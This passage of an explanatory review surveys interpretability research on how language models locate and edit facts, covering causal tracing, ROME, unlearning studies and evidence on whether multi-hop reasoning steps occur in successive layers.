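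This experiment also supports the argument about Wolverhampton. Accuracy fell little when the researchers replaced the output of attention in the third and later layers with its average. Attention therefore brings the parts of a name together in the first two layers, and the next few MLPs look up what the combination means.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that extraction is less selective than a database query. Some attention heads in Pythia 2.8B copy "basketball" from the name even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, whoever the subject is. Suppose the first kind gives 3 points each to "basketball" and "USA", and the second gives 2 points to every country. "USA" then scores highest, with 5 points, although no single head identifies Jordan's country. The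 computation is distributed, at least for questions about one fact. Questions that join two facts need a further lookup.

We could easily justify this design or the alternative after the fact. Fetching facts at "Jordan" makes them available for any question that follows, while fetching them only after the question avoids retrieving an unneeded birthplace. To test the reuse explanation, researchers could put the question first, as in "The sport played by Michael Jordan is", and check whether the model then fetches fewer unrelated facts at the name.

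### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already found signs that the name is important, using a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
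3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, then let the model continue from there.

The effect of that activation is

P("Seattle" with noise and the activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise).

If noise lowers the probability of the answer from 0.92 to 0.001 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4, the effect of that activation is 0.399. Repeating the restoration for every layer and position gives a map of where the model carries information about the answer.

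Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 factual statements in the largest GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Late layers at the final position also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there.

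Since earlier layers could have supplied the information in that vector, Meng and colleagues also restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points and attention's at 1.6. In another test, they restored one vector at a time while holding the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from early layers lost their effect, while those from higher layers mostly kept theirs. This suggests that the middle MLPs do something essential with the name.

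They proposed that these MLPs recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. Geva and colleagues also point to the subject's last token, but give more weight to the lower MLPs. They found that attention heads store some facts too. In about 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2, a head's weights linked the subject to that answer.

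### Writing a new fact into an MLP

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to edit one MLP to change what a model had learned. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory. The neurons' activations are the key, k, and the output W·k is the value stored under that key.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The key, k*, is the average of the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 random openings. A search then finds a new value, v*, that makes "Paris" likely when the MLP outputs it at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't become, say, a French dish. In simplified form, the edit is

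W_new = W + (v* − W·k*) · k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀ·k*)

If we multiply both sides by k*, the old value cancels and only v* remains. For any other key k, the output changes by the difference between the new and old values, multiplied by k*ᵀ·k / (k*ᵀ·k*). This factor is zero when k is at a right angle to k*, so the output stays the same, but when it is 0.1 the output changes by a tenth of the difference. The full method reduces such side effects by accounting for the directions keys commonly use.

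In a test on 7,500 false statements, the edits almost always made the new answer more likely than the true one, including for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the average results of causal tracing. The researchers took this as evidence that they understood where the model stores facts.

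### Is the best place to edit where the fact is?

It seems to follow that if tracing finds a fact in a certain layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. To score an edit, they divided the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest possible increase:

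score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

Many facts seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit GPT-J. Some appeared in layers 16 to 20. Yet edits in the usual layers still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, larger tracing effects went with slightly lower editing success (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this only to 94.8%.

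Those two percentages alone are less impressive than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation may reflect poor results at that layer, and there was little else for tracing to explain.

However, Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, and two versions of ordinary fine-tuning that changed one layer or five. They used each method for five tasks:

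- inserting a false answer
- making the model give the answer it had given under noise
- erasing the right answer
- making the right answer more likely
- making the model give the right answer even when noise hides the subject

Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for the tracing effects to explain, but adding them explained at most another 3.2%. The result also held for GPT-2, for a second set of facts and for other measures of success, including performance on reworded prompts.

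The last task, fact forcing, was a partial exception. With fine-tuning, tracing explained about 3% more of the variation, twice as much as in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues think the two are related because fact forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. Still, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Fact forcing also has little practical use.

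The averages reported by Meng and colleagues can still be correct. Suppose tracing finds one fact in layer 5, another in layer 7 and a third in layer 17, but all three are easiest to edit in layer 6. Tracing then finds the typical fact close to the best layer for editing, but knowing where it finds a particular fact doesn't help us choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped to identify the subject's last token, where ROME edits work better than at other tokens.

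### Why the two might not match

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layers 16 to 18 each add 2 points to the score for "Seattle", and we edit layer 6 so that it leads to 10 more points for "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although layers 16 to 18 may still supply "Seattle". On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Redundancy could have a similar effect, because a site found by tracing need not be the only one that can supply the answer.

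Hase and colleagues see a difficulty with this explanation. Later layers depend on receiving the right input, so it should matter where new information enters. The experiments on swapping layers reduce this problem, since models tolerate a good deal of disorder in their middle layers. But tolerating a swap doesn't show that a model can use a new fact from any layer, and they leave their explanation for others to test.

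They also argue that tracing and editing address different questions. Researchers use tracing to find where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas for editing they need to find where a change to the weights would best alter the output. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that tracing is wrong. But if so, a successful edit doesn't confirm a claim about location either, and many researchers had used edits for that purpose.

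### Removing a fact instead of overriding it

If an edit can override a fact without removing it, the location may matter more for unlearning, where the aim is to make the model forget. Developers might use unlearning to remove private data or dangerous knowledge. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no better a guide to erasing facts, but they tested only whether the model still gave the answer. The model might still contain the fact, and another question could bring it out.

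In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore used stricter tests. They argue that methods like causal tracing favour the parts that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because these parts affect the output most directly. An edit there can leave the fact intact where the model processes the name. They looked for the MLPs that look up the fact by finding the layers where a probe for an athlete's sport improved most rapidly. In two Gemma models and one Llama model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they then fine-tuned only those MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport.

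These edits carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than edits to parts chosen by causal tracing or to the whole model, with accuracy on the new answer more than 40 percentage points higher. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. The difference is explained by the fact that, after the edits based on tracing, the researchers could still use probes to read the original sport from early layers almost every time.

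This is good evidence that location can matter, but the retraining test was informative for only one task. On the other tasks, the models recovered the facts either too easily or hardly at all, wherever the edits were made. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, most choices of location worked about equally well. The results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because Guo and colleagues likewise found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, and based their successful edits on an account of how the model recalls a fact.

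In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded that it doesn't hold. But nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so when this method fails, it is hard to tell whether the location doesn't matter or the researchers had the wrong one.

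### Planting facts in known places

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained two open models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only that group's random 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove email addresses, phone numbers and other details for three of the groups.

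The researchers measured how well each method found the right weights by calculating how often it targeted a weight from the planted set more strongly than one from outside it. Random choice would score 0.5. In the main test, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, even though it was good at stopping the model from giving the email addresses. Two of the methods try to locate knowledge before changing it, and they did no better.

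A simple method that was given the planted locations removed the addresses well and kept most of the model's other abilities. Its removal of addresses was also the hardest to reverse. The researchers retrained each model on other people's details, then asked up to 200 times for each removed address, and the model edited with this method revealed the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well.

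The experiment shows that if a fact has a specific location, knowing that location can help. It provides less evidence about whether existing methods can find facts in ordinary models, because training is unlikely to confine a person's details to a random scattering of weights. One of the methods edits early-to-middle layers based on earlier causal tracing, which the researchers didn't repeat on their own models. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories in such limited places.

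How cleanly a fact can be edited may depend as much on its overlap with other facts as on its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models that differed in how much they mix pieces of knowledge, using the same data and unlearning methods. Models that kept knowledge more separate could forget the target with less damage to the rest. ROME's formula shows one way this could happen, since an edit spreads to other facts in proportion to the overlap between their keys. A fact whose key overlapped with many others would therefore be hard to remove cleanly, even if its location were known exactly.

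It is also unclear how far findings about facts apply to other abilities. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most work on editing concerns facts because they are easy to define and test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a particular capability, which is evidence that capabilities can be located. But damaging an ability to find it is easier than removing it reliably, and the paper distinguishes its aim from unlearning.

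For now, causal tracing is a poor way to choose which layer to edit to change a fact, while targeting the parts of the network that retrieve it has shown promise in some tests. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen parameters from the start, so that they would know where to remove it later.

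## Whether later steps of a problem use later layers

The design-rationale argument is most likely to hold for questions that join two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model seems to need two lookups, one from the song to John Lennon and one from Lennon to Yoko Ono. It can't look up Lennon's wife before it has found Lennon, so it must find her in a later layer. This argument relies on the fixed order of the layers, not on opinions about good design. Researchers call each lookup a hop and the intermediate result, here Lennon, the bridge.

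### When the order follows

If layer i adds the bridge to the residual stream and layer j uses it to produce the answer, j must be greater than i, unless attention and the MLP do the two steps within one layer. This holds however the model is trained, but only if the model derives its answer from the bridge. The model may instead have memorised a shortcut from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, because many texts mention her close to the song.

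The model could also add up partial evidence, as Pythia 2.8B does for single facts. If "Imagine" raises the scores of everyone connected with Lennon, and "spouse of the performer" raises the scores of people who married musicians, Yoko Ono could get the highest score without the model working out who performed the song. Partial evidence might also produce a weak version of the answer in an early layer, which a proper lookup confirms later.

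Work at another token position can hide the order. The model has all the information it needs once it reaches "Imagine", so it could do both lookups there and copy only the result to "is", where it has to give its answer. A researcher who examined only "is" would find Yoko Ono without Lennon, or before him if his name was copied there later. The rule still holds for the network as a whole, but readings from a single position may not follow it.

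A model could also skip the expected steps in arithmetic. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it could compute 4 × 2 = 8 and 17 × 2 = 34 in parallel and then add 8, 34 and 7, without ever producing 21, the first step of the usual method. The architecture therefore guarantees the order of two steps only if the model takes those steps, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Finding the bridge first

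Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six Llama and Pythia models for both lookups. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To exclude shortcuts, they removed any question that a model could answer when the prompt left out the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or the words linking the song to the bridge ("The spouse of Imagine is").

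They read the vectors with Patchscopes, a method that uses the model itself to put an activation into words. They inserted a vector from the question into a prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and let the model continue the text. If any of three continuations named Lennon, they counted the vector as containing Lennon. The table gives the average layer at which each name first became readable, for questions the models answered correctly. "Subject" means the last token of the song's title, and "end" means the last token of the question.

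| Model | Number of layers | Bridge at subject | Bridge at end | Answer at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge became readable at the subject before the answer became readable at the end, on average 3.6 to 9.2 layers earlier, which fits the design argument. Biran and colleagues also found signs of relevant information moving from the subject to the end, mostly in the middle layers, in 78% to 97% of these questions. In one test, they stopped the end from attending to the subject and checked whether the answer changed.

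At the last token, however, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the bridge, on average, in three of the six models. That would be puzzling if the model had to bring Lennon to the last token before it could find Yoko Ono, but not if it can do some of the work at other tokens. The averages also cover different sets of questions, because each includes only the cases where Patchscopes found the name. Patchscopes found the bridge at the subject in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions.

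The argument predicts the order of the steps but not which layers they use. For example, it could not have predicted that the bridge would first appear about 14% of the way through Pythia 12B and 34% of the way through Llama 3 70B.

### Feeding a late result back

A programmer would write one routine for looking up facts and call it twice, but a transformer can't return to an earlier layer while it is processing a token. If its lower layers have identified Lennon, its upper layers must be able to look up Yoko Ono from Lennon themselves. Biran and colleagues suggest that models fail when they reach the intermediate answer too late, when the remaining layers don't contain the next fact required.

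They tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in these failures than in the successes. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it appeared at layer 11.9 in the failures and layer 8.9 in the successes. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier in the failures, so the averages only weakly support this explanation.

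In their main test, back-patching, they recorded a vector in one layer, ran the question again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model use its lower layers a second time. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer to 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong.

These figures count a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed for

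1 − 0.999^496 ≈ 39%

of the questions. The pairs aren't independent, and luck alone doesn't explain the pattern of successes. In Llama 2 13B, for example, back-patching at the end of the question worked best when the vector went from an upper layer to a lower one, as the explanation predicts. But to estimate how often late lookup causes failure, it would be better to choose one pair of layers using some of the questions and then test it on the rest.

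Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, only partly agree that the lookup comes too late. They put the questions in the opposite order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". In 568 questions about people, Llama 2 7B preferred the right answer (here, Leopold) in 52.3% of cases and the bridge (here, Mozart's mother, Maria) in 42.4%.

Word order helps to explain these errors. The model processes "mother" without access to the later word "spouse", so it treats this token exactly as it would in "Mozart's mother is", and its upper layers prepare the answer "Maria" there. Yu and colleagues found that in the failures, attention copied this upper-layer information to the end of the question at about layer 28 of 32. The few remaining layers did raise the score of "Leopold", but the copied information raised the score of "Maria" more. On this account, the model does perform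 the second lookup, but too weakly for "Leopold" to outscore "Maria".

As a remedy, they let lower layers attend to the upper-layer vectors of other positions. This improved four language models on five reasoning datasets, and on arithmetic a one-layer transformer with this change performed as well as an ordinary two-layer one. But the change gives the model more computation steps, so it might help regardless of what caused the failures. Evidence from back-patching has the same weakness.

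### Putting the facts in order by force

Even careful filtering can't guarantee that a model has never seen the answer to a two-hop question about real people, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 phrasings of each. They also trained the models on two-hop questions about 450 such pairs of facts. Then they asked questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" about another 243 pairs, whose facts the models had seen only separately.

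The models recalled the separate facts and usually answered well if they could write out the steps, but all four performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is that the facts were in the wrong order. If training had put Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the model would find Hay too late. But Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't explain a complete failure. If each fact were equally likely to be in any of 32 layers, independently of the other, the marriage would come first with a probability of

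(1 − 1/32)/2 ≈ 48%.

If order were the only obstacle, the model should therefore answer about half of the questions. It should do better if it stores facts more than once. With two randomly placed copies of each fact, and ignoring ties, the order fails only if both copies of the birthplace come before both copies of the marriage, which happens one time in six.

They then tried to make Llama 3 8B store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, then trained all layers on two-hop questions, and went through these stages twice. The model still answered new two-hop questions at chance. Its loss on them fell slightly but stayed close to the loss for random answers.

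This result seriously weakens the argument that a model can take two steps if its facts are in the right layers, though the test had flaws. The last stage of training changed all the layers, so the facts may not have stayed where the earlier stages put them. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at writing out the steps.

In a second attempt, Balesni and colleagues rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have answered new questions if it had represented the bridge for them.

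The models could sometimes do two-hop reasoning silently. Llama 3 8B did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Seeing the facts in one document might have taught it a shortcut from Russ to Showing, but another experiment ruled out shortcuts. In that experiment, Balesni and colleagues linked invented people to real things. For example, they gave someone a favourite programming language and then asked who created it. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without writing anything first. It knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so combining them perfectly would have given a score of about 64%.

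They suggest that the failures come from a mismatch between two roles of the bridge. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ, and to use "Hay" as an input from the text when it learns about Hay's birthplace. A two-hop question requires the model to use its own output as an input, and the two may have different forms.

### The right layer but the wrong form

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) supports this explanation in a small model. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about invented symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but the two-hop questions it saw used only 95% of the facts. We can call those facts practised and the others unpractised.

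The model learned to answer new two-hop questions that combined practised facts. After more training, it also improved on questions whose first fact was unpractised, as long as the second fact, which led from the bridge to the answer, was practised. It stayed near chance when the second fact was unpractised.

The steps were nevertheless in the expected order. According to the logit lens, the model had found the bridge by layer 5, and the answer became more likely in later layers. To test whether these layers used the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced its layer-5 vector with one for the same entity from a different fact. As training went on, the model became more likely to answer correctly after this swap. Performance dropped when they added noise to the vector instead.

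They traced the failures to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. A linear map was almost enough to predict the final vector from the one at layer 5. The upper layers therefore never need to learn an unpractised fact. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge and pass it to upper layers that haven't learned how to use it.

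Two remedies support this diagnosis. In the first, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on unpractised facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens. This made the model much better at answering two-hop questions, although the extra training included none.

In the second, they made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so that the model runs the same lookup routine twice, as a programmer would have it do. Accuracy on questions that ended with an unpractised fact rose from near chance to 97% when the fact before it had been practised, and to 84% when it had not. For natural-language facts, a model with shared weights reached 79% and 66% respectively. Sharing also made the form of the bridge more consistent. The cosine similarity between the layer-5 vector for the bridge and the layer-1 vector for the same entity's own token was about zero in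 the ordinary model and 0.81 in the shared one.

These results may also explain what Balesni and colleagues found surprising. Their question about Hay's birthplace depends on an unpractised fact. Their training put such facts in upper layers, but it taught those layers to start from a name in the text rather than from a bridge the model had found itself. The model may, however, have had plenty of practice with real facts about programming languages in its original training. If so, we would expect the partial success with invented people, since the only unpractised fact comes first. One could test this with a chain that starts with a real fact and ends with an invented one.

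### Answers that appear before the bridge

The expected order becomes less clear with more than two hops. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions of two to four hops. They included only questions for which a model answered the whole question and every hop correctly. The table shows the average layer at which Patchscopes first found the first bridge at the subject, and the average layer at which it first found the answer at the end of the question.

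| Hops | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, first bridge | Llama 3, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer appears at an earlier layer than the result of the first hop. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and conclude that models don't generally solve such questions one hop at a time. At the end of four-hop questions, the results appeared in completely reversed order in both models. In Llama 3, the result of the first hop appeared there at layer 19.4, the second at 13.2, the third at 6.1 and the answer at 4.2.

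However, the averages in the table show the inversion in only one of six cases. GPT-J found the first bridge about four layers before the answer, even with four hops.

The method may also detect names too early. Patchscopes can produce nearly random text when it reads an early layer, and random text often contains common names such as those of countries. Because the researchers record the first layer where a name appears, one false hit in an earlier layer makes the result too early. If each layer had an independent 3% chance of producing a certain country's name by accident, the chance of at least one false hit in ten layers would be about 26%.

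Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. The inversion in Llama 3 remained but shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. A further check would be to count how often the method finds a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another country, in the same early layers.

They also compared individual questions in Llama 3. The answer appeared strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. So inversions also occur with two hops, although they don't show up in the averages. A random order would give about 45% after allowing for ties, so the four-hop figure is too high to come from purely random errors. It could still come from errors that favour the answer, for example because answers are more often common names.

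If the answer really did appear early, the model would have reached it without first identifying the bridge, perhaps from partial evidence, and this wouldn't break the rule about layers. Liu and colleagues similarly propose that the words read so far make some answers likely even in early layers, and that attention in deeper layers then selects among the facts the model has recalled. Their questions may also allow shortcuts, whereas Biran and colleagues removed the obvious ones.

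To test whether the early answer matters, the researchers replaced single activations with those from a run in which noise hid the subject. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than replacing activations at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacements near the end had much less effect than those at the subject. The early answer therefore seems least important in the model where the inversion is clearest. Each replacement also changes everything else in the vector, so even the effect in GPT-J may not come from removing the answer.

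### Harder problems and the same depth

If steps that depend on each other need successive layers, longer problems should use more of the network. Csordás and colleagues state this prediction explicitly and add that later steps of a calculation should happen in later layers. They measured each layer's influence with their layer-skipping test, counting only the effects on later tokens. If e_l is the influence of layer l, the depth score is

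d = Σ_l l · e_l / Σ_l e_l

A higher score means that later layers have more of the influence. The researchers used 20 random problems for each level of difficulty in a collection of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of hops in the collection of factual questions that Liu and colleagues also used. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of hops, in the Llama models or in Qwen 3.

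This is evidence against a large shift towards later layers, but the score could miss a small one. In Llama 3 70B, Biran and colleagues found the bridge and the answer fewer than four layers apart on average. If an extra hop moved a tenth of the total influence up by four layers, the score would rise by only 0.4 layers out of 80. The score also excludes effects on the next token, and a lookup at the end of a question may mainly affect that token. The problems were sampled at random, so the model may have been unable to solve many of them, and a difficult mathematics problem doesn't necessarily need a longer chain of steps.

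In a more direct test, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector in one layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. This shows up to which layer the model uses the information at that token. In a chain of sums, every number mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and hardly at all afterwards. If the model had worked step by step, one might expect it to use the later numbers until later layers, so the researchers concluded that it wasn't combining results.

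However, this test finds the last layer in which the model reads a number from its original position. The model could copy all the numbers to the end of the question by the middle layers and then do the sums there one after another. The vectors at the original positions would then stop mattering at the same depth, even though the model did the sums in later layers.

The flat result isn't a consequence of the transformer architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps did use later layers. The effect was stronger in a model that reuses the same layers, and stronger still when the model wasn't trained to predict the questions. They judged this by eye from a few examples. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic changed its use of depth very little. Training may therefore determine whether a model does successive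 steps in successive layers.

### Intermediate results in order

The clearest sequence of steps comes from Claude Opus 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applied the Jacobian lens at the last token. The lens's top word became 21 about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, in the final layers. They report that activation patching showed these numbers affecting the calculation at the same depths.

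The order is informative because the model could have avoided 21 by multiplying first. But all three numbers rose together in the lens's ranking through the early part of the workspace and separated only later. The gap between 21 and 42 is also only about two sampled layers. And this is a single calculation, although readers can change the numbers in an interactive version.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use the bridge to answer two-hop questions. In 50 questions, they swapped the bridge's lens direction with that of another item from the same category. A model that relies on the bridge should then give the new item's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. The test is demanding because a swap that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce that answer.

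Sonnet 4.5 seems to use the bridge before it has found the answer. In the successful trials, swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for the bridge already contained some of the answer, as "spider" might contain a little of "8", swapping the bridge would change the answer without a second lookup, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

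The result doesn't depend entirely on the lens either. For 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues represented each bridge by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this average into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the lens part produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions for the bridge.

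When the swap failed, the model may have used a shortcut or partial evidence, or the lens direction may have matched the bridge poorly. We can't tell which from the success rates, so they aren't estimates of how often the model reasons in two steps.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | Models | Task | How the researchers read or measured it | Causal test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
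| Biran and colleagues | Llama 2 and 3, Pythia | Real facts, two hops, obvious shortcuts removed | Patchscopes | Back-patching, blocked attention | Bridge at the subject before answer at the end |
| Balesni and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Invented facts, two hops | Accuracy and loss | Training facts into chosen layers | Correct order didn't help |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight-layer transformer | Invented symbols, two hops | Logit lens | Replacing the bridge's vector | Bridge before answer, but failure on unpractised facts |
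| Liu and colleagues | GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | Real facts, two to four hops | Patchscopes | Replacing single activations | Answer often before first bridge with four hops |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 | Real facts, mathematics | Influence on later layers | Skipping layers, erasing vectors | No shift with difficulty or hops |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 4.5 models | Real facts, one calculation | Jacobian lens | Swapping the bridge | Bridge used before answer, 21 before 42 before 49 |

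Biran and Liu's results differ less than their conclusions do. Both teams used Patchscopes on Llama 3 8B, and both found that on two-hop questions the bridge appeared on average about five layers before the answer. They differ by about four layers on where the bridge first appears, which shows how much these readings depend on the questions. The main difference is that Liu and colleagues also tested longer chains and drew a conclusion about those.

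Some of the remaining conflict comes from different standards for when a number has appeared. In Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose together and then reached the top in order. A researcher who recorded the first faint sign of each number might have found them in any order, including the reverse. So one model can contain both an early, weak answer and a later, step-by-step calculation. Patchscopes may detect the weak answer, while the swaps test the calculation.

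The conflict between Csordás and Gurnee is more likely to be at least partly real. A model could do all its steps in order within a fixed band of layers, which would keep the depth score flat, but the layers in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B depend little on each other's results. If Llama calculated as Opus 4.5 seems to, with 42 depending on 21 about three-quarters of the way up, skipping the layers that produce 21 should have changed the later ones considerably. The models may work differently, since Opus 4.5 is newer and much more capable, or the difference may come from the tasks. Running the same calculation through both sets of tests on one open model would help settle this.

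Researchers also disagree about why models fail two-hop questions. Late lookup, competition from the bridge and a mismatch in the bridge's form are all possible explanations, but each predicts that a model will do better if its lower layers get another chance to process the bridge, so back-patching can't distinguish between them. The forced-placement experiment suggests that order isn't the whole explanation, and the results of giving the upper layers extra training favour the mismatch explanation, but only in a very small model.

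For two hops, the swaps are the best evidence that capable models often take dependent steps in the expected order. For four hops, the main evidence is readings that may be too early. Researchers could swap the first bridge in four-hop questions and check the early layers at the end of the question. If the old answer is still readable there but the model's final answer changes to match the new bridge, the early answer was a guess that later layers replaced.
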